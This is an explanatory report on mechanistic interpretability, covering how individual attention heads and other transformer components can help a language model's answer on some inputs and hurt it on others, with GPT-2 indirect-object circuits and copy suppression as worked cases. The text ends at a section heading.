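# When the same model component supports right answers on some inputs and wrong answers on others

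## What it means for a component's contribution to change sign

A language model is a program that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain those scores from the model's internal workings. They isolate one part of a model, measure how much it adds to the score of a given answer, and describe the part by that effect, for example as copying names or lowering the score of repeated words. In several documented cases, a part that pushes toward the right answer on some inputs pushes toward a wrong answer on others, although such descriptions usually assume that a part plays the same role on every input. The literature has no settled name for this reversal, but "polarity flip" describes it plainly.

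In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, completes three-letter acronyms. After "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the right next token is "O". Three parts of the model, numbered 10.10, 9.9 and 8.11, mattered most for the task, and they appeared to work by copying the first letter of the third word. The researchers then used an automatic search to replace the third word until the model chose a wrong letter, and collected 1,000 such failures. Words beginning with A or S were heavily over-represented among them. On the failures with A, all three parts contributed against the right letter. Part 10.10 did so most strongly, and it raised the score for Q instead.

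The negative contribution could mean that 10.10 did something new on those words, or that it did what it always does and this happens to be wrong for those words.

### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are mostly transformers, and much of the vocabulary for analyzing them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running sum of the original vector and the layers' results is called the *residual stream*. Layers can't overwrite the stream, so a later layer can undo what an earlier one added only by adding the opposite.

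Most layers have two halves. The attention half consists of several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position up to and including it. Each position receives a weight based on how well its key matches the query, and the weights add up to one. The head also computes a value for each position, and its output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through a fixed matrix. Queries and keys determine which positions a head copies from, and values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. A head with unchanged copying machinery produces a different output when its attention weights move to a different word.

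The other half is the *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer*, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. Elhage and colleagues mostly left MLP layers out of their analysis, along with the normalisation steps that rescale the stream.

At the last position, the model normalises the stream and compares it with each vocabulary token's *unembedding vector*, a stored vector for that token. The result is the token's *logit*, or raw score. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Gao and Gao (2026) note in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* that a gap of 2 makes one token about seven times as probable as the other.

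A *component* is any part of the model that adds its output to the residual stream, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour, which they must define first. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a set of prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer to each, and a measure of success. When researchers call a component helpful or harmful, that judgement therefore applies to a particular set of prompts.

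### Splitting an answer into contributions

Because the residual stream is a sum, the model's answer splits into a sum as well. Take an input x with a right answer r and a wrong answer w. Write oᵢ(x) for the output of component i at the last position, u_r and u_w for the two unembedding vectors, and ρ(x) for the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Then

logit(r) − logit(w) ≈ c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x),

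where cᵢ(x) = oᵢ(x) · (u_r − u_w) / ρ(x).

The dot product measures how far the component's output points from the wrong answer toward the right one. A positive cᵢ(x) raises the right answer relative to the wrong one, and a negative cᵢ(x) lowers it. (The normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which one can fold into the unembedding vectors. The vector of the input token itself counts as one of the components.)

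Gao and Gao tested the formula on a task in which a model labels a sentence after seeing examples with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, the summed contributions matched the real logit difference to within 0.045 on average. On prompts with twelve examples, that difference was 0.68 in favour of the right label. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, heads in the nine layers before them +0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11. Negative contributions are thus ordinary, even when the model answers correctly.

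The difference between the right and wrong answers' logits is a better measure of a component's contribution than the right answer's logit alone, because a logit has no natural zero. A component that raises every token's logit equally leaves the output probabilities unchanged, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that such a constant cancels in the difference. Any amount that a component adds equally to both candidates cancels too. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a tiny model with two heads, trained to pick one of two names. One head mainly adds up signals for both names, while the other separates the correct name from the incorrect one. The two heads would look far more alike than they are if we measured only their effect on the correct name's logit.

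### What the common measurements measure

*Direct logit attribution* computes the cᵢ(x) from a single ordinary run of the model, without any intervention. It captures only what a component adds to the answer directly, not its effects through later components. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, further split an attention head's contribution by source position. Each earlier token's part is the attention weight on that token times what its value adds to the logit. If a head's contribution changes between two inputs, this split shows whether the weights, the values, or both changed.

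*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its output on an unrelated input, then letting the rest of the model run. The component was helping if the logit difference falls and hurting if it rises. This change includes any effects the replacement has through later components.

*Activation patching* is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one chosen value with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". The two prompts share grammar and subject matter, so only components that handle the difference between the landmarks show an effect. A component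 that pushes equally toward "some city" in both runs shows no effect, however large its contribution.

Attribution gives a *direct effect*, while ablation and patching in their usual form give a *total effect*, which also includes whatever reaches the answer through later components. The two can differ widely. In one experiment, Gao and Gao copied the outputs of twenty heads from a second prompt, in which a sentence belonged to the other class. This moved the logit difference by 1.08, but by only 0.39 when they also froze the inputs to the last six layers so that nothing there could react. Attribution assigns the effect to the component that writes the answer last, whereas patching assigns it to the component that supplied the information.

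Later components can also cancel a change. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) explain that if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token, but ablating it reduces the total for that token by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. This is called *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a model with seven billion parameters and found that it restored about 70% of the loss in the middle layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that much of this compensation comes from opposition already present before the ablation, rather than from a reaction to damage. The study used models that judge statements true or false, and gradually reduced the signal from one or two important neurons to zero, then reversed it. Many later neurons had already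 been opposing that signal. As the signal weakened, their opposition shrank, and past some point they supported the original verdict. One neuron's contribution in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9, although its coupling to the earlier signal, over the range of normal activity, stayed the same.

The formula above is accurate for one run, but because of normalisation, removing a component also changes ρ(x) and therefore every other contribution. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared attribution with the exact direct effect for all attention heads of GPT-2 small and found an average gap of 49% of the effect's size. In a version of the model without normalisation, the gap was zero. Rushing and Nanda found a head with a positive direct effect, yet replacing its output with zeros could raise the right token's logit, even though only normalisation lay between the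 head and the model's output. Two accepted methods can therefore disagree about the sign, which is one source of measurement artefacts.

### Defining a polarity flip

The *polarity* of a component on an input x is the sign of cᵢ(x). A component's polarity flips between inputs x and x′ if cᵢ(x) and cᵢ(x′) have opposite signs, each measured toward the right answer for its own input.

Most published results concern groups of inputs, usually comparing those the model gets right with those it gets wrong. In this comparison, a component flips if its average contribution is positive in one group and negative in the other. Zhang and colleagues sort the inputs by *answer margin*, the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, so a negative margin means the model made an error.

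On an error, the components' contributions add up to a negative number by definition, so it is unsurprising that some of them are lower there than on correct answers. But no component has to change sign. If one component contributes +3 on correct answers and +1 on errors, and another contributes −2 on both, the model's answer changes but neither component's sign does. A component's average contribution on errors can also be negative even though it supports the right answer on most of them. For example, a component that contributes +0.2 on nine errors and −3 on a tenth has an average of −0.12.

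When a head's contribution changes sign but keeps its size, the answer's margin shifts by twice that size. Gao and Gao found no head that contributed more than 0.2 to the answer directly. At that limit, an answer with a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, but a change of 1.3 between two prompts can come from only four, because each head that goes from +0.2 to −0.2 shifts the margin by 0.4.

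### Toward which answer?

Everything so far takes the right answer as the reference. Researchers often choose another one, and the sign depends on the choice.

One alternative is to measure contributions toward the answer the model gave. McGrath and colleagues use the model's most probable token, and Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, use the plus or minus sign that the model wrote. This makes no difference when the model is correct, because the answer it gave is the right one. When the model is wrong and there are only two candidate answers, every sign reverses, so a contribution of +2 toward the given answer is −2 toward the right one. A component's contribution can therefore keep the same sign in one paper and change sign in another, even on identical data.

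Another option is to measure contributions toward a token fixed in advance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word, measures contributions toward that word whether or not the model produces it. A fixed token is useful for spotting a component that always pushes in the same direction.

With more than two candidates, the sign of a component's contribution can also depend on which wrong answer is used for comparison. García-Carrasco and colleagues compare the right letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter, which varies from prompt to prompt. A component could therefore write exactly the same vector on two prompts and receive opposite signs because it was compared against a different wrong letter.

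The best reference for measuring a component's contribution depends on the question being asked. The right answer is useful for judging whether the component helps, while the answer the model gave is useful for finding what produced the output. A statement that a component "changed sign" is incomplete unless it specifies the reference.

### Three components, five inputs

A small invented model shows how different mechanisms produce the same reversal. It outputs either a plus or a minus, and three components determine which. Normalisation does not affect the output.

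- The *stamp* adds 1.0 to "minus" on every input.
- The *copying head* looks back at two signs earlier in the text, one plus and one minus, and adds 1.5 to whichever it attends to. If it divides its attention, it divides the 1.5 in the same proportion.
- The *amplifier* comes last and adds 2.0 to whichever sign is ahead after the other two.

The contributions below are toward the right sign.

| Input | Right sign | Copying head | Stamp | Amplifier | Sum | Model writes |
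|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | minus | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +4.5 | minus (correct) |
| B | plus | +1.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +2.5 | plus (correct) |
| C | plus | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −4.5 | minus (wrong) |
| D | plus | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 | minus (wrong) |
| E | minus | −1.5 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 | plus (wrong) |

The contributions of all three components change sign between A and C only because the right answer changes. Each component writes exactly the same push toward "minus" on both inputs. B and C are more informative to compare because plus is right on both. The stamp contributes −1.0 each time, so its sign stays the same. The copying head's contribution changes sign because it attends to the plus on B and to the minus on C. The amplifier's contribution also changes sign, even though it follows the same rule on both inputs, because on C that rule reinforces an existing mistake.

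Across the five rows, the stamp's polarity depends on which sign is right, not on whether the model succeeds. It is negative on B, a correct answer, and positive on E, an error. The amplifier is positive on every correct answer and negative on every error, so its contribution will always seem to change sign when researchers sort inputs by outcome. Measured toward the sign the model wrote, however, it contributes +2.0 in all five rows. The stamp is just as constant when measured toward "minus". The copying head has no such fixed reference, because what it writes depends on its attention. On D, it puts two thirds of its attention weight on the plus and one third on the minus, which leaves +0.5 for the right answer even though the model gets D wrong.

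Row D also shows that direct and total effects can differ greatly. The stamp's direct contribution is −1.0, but removing it would change the sum by 5.0, from −2.5 to +2.5, because "plus" would then lead by 0.5 and the amplifier would add its 2.0 to "plus".

Group averages can make the stamp appear to flip polarity even though its output never varies. Suppose that minus is the right answer for 80% of the inputs the model answers correctly and 20% of those it gets wrong. The stamp's contribution then averages +0.6 on correct answers and −0.6 on errors. Comparing only inputs with the same right answer removes this flip, but would not remove the amplifier's.

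When a reversal is reported, the component may be pushing the same way on every input, which helps on some inputs and not on others. It may instead be strengthening whichever answer is already ahead, or its own input may have changed, most often because its attention has moved. The cases in the following sections test these explanations one by one, along with a fourth possibility, that the reversal is an artefact of the measurement and no component actually behaves that way.

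## Wrong names in GPT-2: heads that copy whichever name they are directed to

GPT-2 small has close counterparts to the invented model's copying head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) found them while working out how the model continues sentences about one person giving something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called *indirect object identification*, or IOI. John is the subject, and his name appears twice. One rule solves every sentence of this kind: find the names, discard the repeated one and write the other.

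Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with common first names, places and objects. On 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. They explained this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which later became a standard test bed for interpretability methods. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split the heads' weight matrices into small parts and recovered several of the circuit's steps without specifying in advance what to look for.

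### The circuit, step by step

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Layers and heads are both numbered from zero, so "9.9" is the tenth head of the tenth layer. The circuit works as follows on the example sentence.

1. At the second "John", *Duplicate Token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record where it stands. *Induction heads* reach the same result indirectly. Heads in earlier layers have already marked "went", the word after the first "John", with the information that "John" came before it. The induction heads attend to that mark and so locate the first mention.
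2. At "to", the last word, four *S-Inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and pick up this record. Their output enters the queries of later heads and makes those heads attend less to "John".
3. Also at "to", three *Name Movers* (9.9, 10.0 and 9.6) attend to the names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Here that is mostly "Mary".
4. Two *Negative Name Movers* (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names as well, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. On a typical prompt they reduce the right answer's lead.

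GPT-2 also has eight *Backup Name Movers*. They contribute little until an experimenter removes the three main Name Movers, and then they take over much of the copying. One of them, 10.10, is the head that raised the score for Q on the failed acronyms. The Name Mover 9.9 also took part in the acronym task.

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the answer with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that copies a head's output from a second prompt but lets the change reach only chosen later components. Their second prompts contained three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. In a separate test of whether the Name Movers copy, they took the model's internal vector for a name and computed what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For all three Name Movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the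 time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test used names in general, so it measured copying whether or not a name was the right answer.

When the researchers knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and head 10.7, which normally opposes the right answer, began to support it. They could not explain why, though later work describes the negative heads as suppressing words that earlier layers already favour, which would leave them less to suppress after the knockout. This reversal came from damaging the model, whereas this report concerns polarity flips between inputs to an intact model.

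### Reversing the signal to the Name Movers

If Name Movers copy whatever they attend to, then turning their attention to "John" should make them support "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the output of the S-Inhibition heads, where they identified two signals that normally steer the Name Movers away from "John". The *token signal* identifies the repeated name, and the *position signal* identifies where that name first appears.

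To separate the signals, the researchers ran the model on altered prompts, saved the S-Inhibition heads' output and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. For example, swapping the two names in the opening clause reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged, because John is still the subject of the second clause. The table gives the average logit difference between the right name and the subject for each combination.

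| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The values are close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is +1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is +1, 0 or −1 for the three token signals from top to bottom. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes IOI, assigns the position signal to three of the S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.6) and the token signal to the fourth (8.10).

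With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The Name Movers now attended to the first "John" and copied it. Neither the text nor any weight had changed. A rough formula captures the result. Write a_IO for a head's attention to the indirect object and a_S for its attention to the subject. Its contribution toward the right name, relative to the subject, is then approximately

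c ≈ k · (a_IO − a_S),

where k is the strength with which it copies. (This ignores attention to other words, differences between names and the final normalisation.) For a Name Mover k is positive, so the contribution turns negative as soon as the subject receives more attention than the indirect object, even if k stays exactly the same. For a Negative Name Mover k is negative, and the same shift of attention would turn its usual opposition into support.

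The experimenters caused this reversal themselves, so it doesn't show whether the model's own mistakes arise in the same way. The published circuit was poorly suited to answering that question.

### Circuits that lose the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model they are supposed to explain. Their 100,000 IOI test prompts included 884 on which GPT-2 small scored the subject above the indirect object. They ran each circuit with everything outside it ablated, and compared its choice with the model's choice, whether or not that was the right answer. This gives two measures:

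- *Correct agreement* is the share of prompts the model answers correctly on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- *Error agreement* is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives exactly the same wrong answer.

IOI has only two candidate names, so when the model is wrong, the circuit agrees with it whenever the circuit picks the subject. In tasks with more candidates, picking a different wrong answer counts as a disagreement. A circuit that always chose the indirect object would agree with the model on 100% of its correct answers and 0% of its errors.

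The usual measure, *faithfulness*, averages over all prompts. Zhang and colleagues normalise it as

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅),

where m_C is the circuit's average margin in favour of the right name, m_M is the full model's, and m_∅ is the margin that remains when nothing is left in the circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model's average margin. The table shows the results under *mean ablation*, which replaces each omitted output with its average over prompts that have three different names. The last column is the gap between correct agreement and error agreement.

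| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Error agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 84.3 points |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 11.8% | 85.5 points |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 41.7% | 57.4 points |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 11.4% | 86.9 points |

The four circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices. The researchers set the three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, to match the model's full output probabilities, wrong answers included. So if their circuits matched the model's errors poorly, it can't be because the search rewarded only right answers.

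Errors make up less than 1% of IOI prompts, so a search can find a circuit that matches the model well on average but reproduces few of them. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search. Agreement with the model on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Changing the ablation had a similar effect on the manual circuit. With values from individual prompts instead of averages, it reproduced 40.6% of errors but only 91.2% of correct choices. Some of the improvement on errors may therefore come from a circuit that is wrong more often overall. The IOI gaps also persist when errors are compared only with correct answers of similarly small margin.

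### Restoring omitted heads

The manual circuit includes the Name Movers, which could write the wrong name, but on most of the full model's errors they write the right one. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched the heads omitted from the circuit for what causes these errors.

Each of the 3,574 candidates for restoration was one head at one kind of position, such as the last word or the indirect object, and together they covered all 144 heads. At every step, the researchers used gradients to estimate which additions would help most, then tested the best few exactly, singly and in groups. They scored each extended circuit by its error agreement, with a heavy penalty for losing more than half a percentage point of correct agreement and a small one for each added output. Finally, they removed every addition the circuit didn't need, which left 63.

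On 26,000 new prompts, the manual circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's 225 errors and the extended circuit reproduced 75.1%. Extending the circuit lowered correct agreement from 99.34% to 98.93%. As a control, random extensions with the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors (median 29%), so restoring almost any heads recovers some errors, but far fewer than restoring the selected ones. A second control kept the manual circuit unchanged and raised the subject's logit by a fixed amount on every prompt. It reproduced only 20.4% of the errors for the same drop in correct agreement. The added heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

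However, they don't isolate those prompts cleanly. Correct answers are so common that a loss of 0.41 points in correct agreement amounts to 106 prompts, compared with a gain in agreement on 137 errors. Based on the published percentages, the extended circuit chooses the subject on about 169 of the model's errors, but also on about 276 prompts that the model answers correctly. The full model therefore makes the same error in only about 38% of the cases where the extended circuit writes a wrong name, compared with about 16% for the manual circuit. On another 5,200 prompts, the extension lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the researchers had allowed in their search. But when they used values from individual prompts instead of averages, the extension raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%.

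### Two routes to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues then examined the 137 errors that the extension had added. One of their examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher.

Most of these errors pass through the Name Movers' queries. In the extended circuit, the added heads change what the S-Inhibition heads write after attending to the second "Courtney". The researchers inserted only that change into the queries of the manual circuit's Name Movers, including the negative and backup ones, and left the keys and values unchanged. The manual circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified could therefore produce these mistakes without any new name-copying head, once they received the altered signal.

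The altered signal depends partly on the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced what the added heads had retrieved from the object's position with what they would have retrieved if the object had been "snack", keeping the rest of the prompt and those heads' attention weights unchanged. The model then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers repeated the substitution but held the S-Inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Information about the object therefore reaches the answer largely through the S-Inhibition heads, but it must also travel by other paths, because the other 39 corrections survived.

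A smaller group of errors involves the Name Movers' keys at the right name. A changed key can draw attention away from a name even when the query is normal. Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside, reasoning that the indirect object appears too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much information about the task. But the extended circuit restores the output of five first-layer heads at the indirect object's position. Two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the manual circuit as Duplicate Token heads, but only at the subject's second mention. Together with the MLP layers, the five heads alter the internal vector of the right name, and later layers compute the Name Movers' keys from that vector.

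Inserting only the altered keys at the right name made the manual circuit reproduce 35 of the 137 errors, while inserting altered keys anywhere else reproduced none. In one traced case, the right name was "Katie" but the model scored "Vanessa" higher. The altered keys reduced a Name Mover's attention to "Katie" and increased a Negative Name Mover's attention to it. Both changes lowered the score of "Katie", because a Name Mover raises the score of the name it attends to and a Negative Name Mover lowers it. In the formula above, a_IO moved in opposite directions for the two heads, while the sign of k stayed the same for each.

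Of the 137 errors, at least 18 must belong to both the group of 120 and the group of 35, so either change alone would have been enough to produce them. As many as 17 errors may belong to neither group.

### A changed function or a changed input?

Whether a Name Mover changes its function on an error depends partly on how we describe that function. A head that writes "Courtney" has stopped performing its function if that function is to write the recipient's name. But if its function is to raise the logit of whichever name it attends to, it does the same thing on right and wrong answers, and only the name differs.

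The experiments favour the narrower description. The 120 reproduced errors are the most direct evidence. The researchers changed only the Name Movers' queries and left their values untouched, so what each head would copy from a given name stayed the same, but the circuit's answer changed. The 2022 reversal experiment had the same result with signals taken from other prompts. But neither experiment compares each Name Mover's direct contribution on the full model's natural successes and errors, so a polarity flip in the strict sense is a well-supported inference from the changed answers.

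Work on a larger model supports the same reading. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium, then tested the model on prompts that list three objects of different colours and ask for the colour of one of them. The model always chose one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The heads that inhibit the wrong name in IOI slightly harmed performance on this task. They spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, and replacing their output with values from another prompt improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%.

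Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and one negative head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The heads that copy colours attended less to the wrong ones, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This shows that redirecting a head's attention can change its effect from slightly harmful to very helpful without changing its weights. The method isn't a practical fix, though, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose the targets.

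Negative heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, so whether they help also depends on which name that is. In GPT-2 small, they attend to the names in general and usually hurt the right answer. The negative head that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second mention of the subject, which is the wrong name. In their path patching, no other head contributed more to the right answer.

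A change in a head's function is easier to recognise when further training alters the weights. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on ordinary IOI sentences. Head 10.10, formerly a Backup Name Mover, began to behave like a main Name Mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. In another experiment, they trained the model on sentences whose final name was random. The main Name Movers could no longer copy the indirect object, and the model scored "Mary" barely above names that did not occur in the prompt. Chhabra and colleagues traced this damage to the S-Inhibition heads, so a head's failure to copy the right name can begin in earlier heads even when training has changed the whole model.

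The narrower description, "it copies what it attends to", is incomplete as an explanation because it leaves out how the head chooses a name. The head makes that choice through its own query and key matrices, and a description that takes the choice as given can't predict an error. Nor is it very informative that the description holds across prompts, since weights don't change between prompts and every component therefore computes a fixed function of its input. The copying description is still useful because it is short and testable. Once we know where a Name Mover attends, we can predict which name it will support. To explain the error, we then have to explain the attention, which leads back to the S-Inhibition heads and from there to the object.

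### The unexplained influence of the object

Earlier results had suggested that the object matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for ordinary IOI prompts on which the manual circuit's output probabilities differed most from the model's. Many of the worst cases involved a "kiss" or a "necklace". They suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive on most prompts but become active for romantic objects. The restored heads fit that general idea, although Zhang and colleagues did not find that romance was the relevant property.

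Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found an even larger effect with eight objects. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. On new random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. But they used a broader definition of failure, letting the model continue freely and counting any first word other than the right name. Since GPT-2 small ranks the subject above the indirect object on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, most of these failures were probably words other than the subject's name. The result is therefore good evidence that the object affects the answer, but weak evidence that the object misdirects the Name Movers.

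Moghadasi and Ghaderi also tried to find the cause inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks the residual stream into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". When they removed it, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature probably just registered the word "keys", and it was the strongest correlate in only one of five samples.

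The "snack" substitution is stronger evidence, because it changed the circuit's answers. But it does not explain why "a bone" would weaken the inhibition of "Courtney" when "a snack" does not. The relevant property of the original objects could be their meaning, how often they follow "gave a", or something with no simple description. Zhang and colleagues also do not explain 56 of the model's errors in the test set, where the extended circuit still gives the right answer. They left every MLP layer running in both circuits and searched only among attention heads, although they found that the MLP layers can strengthen or oppose the changes that lead to a wrong name. Their account covers one circuit in one small model, and for many of that model's errors it traces a path from the object through the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers.

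## An attention head that suppresses words already in the text

GPT-2 small's two Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, usually lower the score of the right name. This is puzzling because training rewards correct predictions of the next word. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text as well as IOI prompts, and found that it mainly lowers the score of words the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Such repetition is often a mistake, so the head helps on average. But in IOI the word the model is about to copy is nearly always the right answer, so the head usually makes the prediction worse.

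### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues illustrate the process with "All's fair in love and war":

1. At "and", earlier components predict "love", which already appears in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" in the lead.

In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing explain that without the head, the model continues with "love and love".

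The researchers first used the model's weights to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a word more than 10% of its attention, that word was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time. When another token was suppressed more, it was usually closely related, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

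To examine where the head attends, they then computed queries from the unembedding vectors of predicted tokens, and keys from the first MLP layer's output for tokens in the text. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the query for a predicted token matched that token's own key better than any other key. The match was much weaker when they computed the queries from the current word instead, so head 10.7 responds mainly to the word that the model is predicting. This comparison was needed because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so a head that looks for earlier copies of the current word could produce a result similar to the first.

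### How much of the head's effect this explains

To test the account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each point in the text, they kept what the head had taken from only 5% of the earlier words, those that the model was predicting most strongly. From this they kept only the part that lowers the attended word's own logit. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_ablated.

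Here D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. D_restricted is the divergence with the restricted head, and D_ablated is the divergence when an average replaces the head's direct contribution to the output. The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%.

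The 76.9% figure depends on using KL divergence, which barely registers changes to tokens that were already improbable, even though such changes can affect the *loss*, the penalty for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Measured by loss, the restricted head preserved 82% of the original head's net effect, but only 45% could be explained when increases and decreases in loss were treated alike. Many other late heads also scored above 50% on the same test, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if ordinary heads scored near zero.

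The attention rule is the weaker part of the account. When the researchers recomputed head 10.7's attention using only the unembedding vectors of the predicted words, they preserved 25% of its effect. Including related words and fitting two corrections for each token raised this to 61%. The head's queries must therefore also use information that the researchers could not identify.

### Why suppression helps on ordinary text and hurts in IOI

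A short calculation shows how the same operation can be good or bad. Suppose the model gives probability p to a word it is about to copy, and the word really does come next in a fraction q of such cases. If a head lowers that word's logit by δ, the average loss changes by

qδ + log(1 − p + p·e^(−δ)).

For small δ, this is approximately (q − p)δ, so suppression lowers the loss when p is greater than q, that is, when the model is too confident in copying. With p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and δ = 1, the loss falls by 0.70 when the copied word is wrong and rises by 0.30 when it is right, for an average improvement of 0.20. In IOI, the model's preferred name is right on more than 99% of prompts, so with the same p and δ, suppression would raise the loss by 0.30 almost every time. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence while most other heads increase it, which is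 consistent with this explanation.

In IOI, head 10.7 suppresses the prediction that the Name Movers supply. When the researchers replaced what the Name Movers send to the negative heads with values from prompts containing three different names, both negative heads divided their attention almost equally between the right name and the subject. Head 10.7 therefore normally attends to "Mary" because the model is about to write "Mary". Its suppression is not limited to names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying gives the right continuation, it opposed copying more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small.

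A suppressing head can also help in IOI by attending to the wrong name, as in GPT-2 medium. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports such heads in Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from throughout training. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, head 8.9 places 93% of its attention on the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's score. Replacing the head's output with an average reduced the right name's lead of about 3.8 logits by 2.66.

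Early in training, head 8.9 barely attended to the subject, while other heads were already copying it. The model chose the right name only 32% of the time. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the early model's head 8.9 with the trained version, accuracy rose to 69%. Copying developed before suppression, which is consistent with McDougall and colleagues' suggestion that negative heads form to correct naive copying. But this doesn't prove their suggestion, since the training data could also determine which ability develops first.

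### Making Llama 2 suppress the right answer

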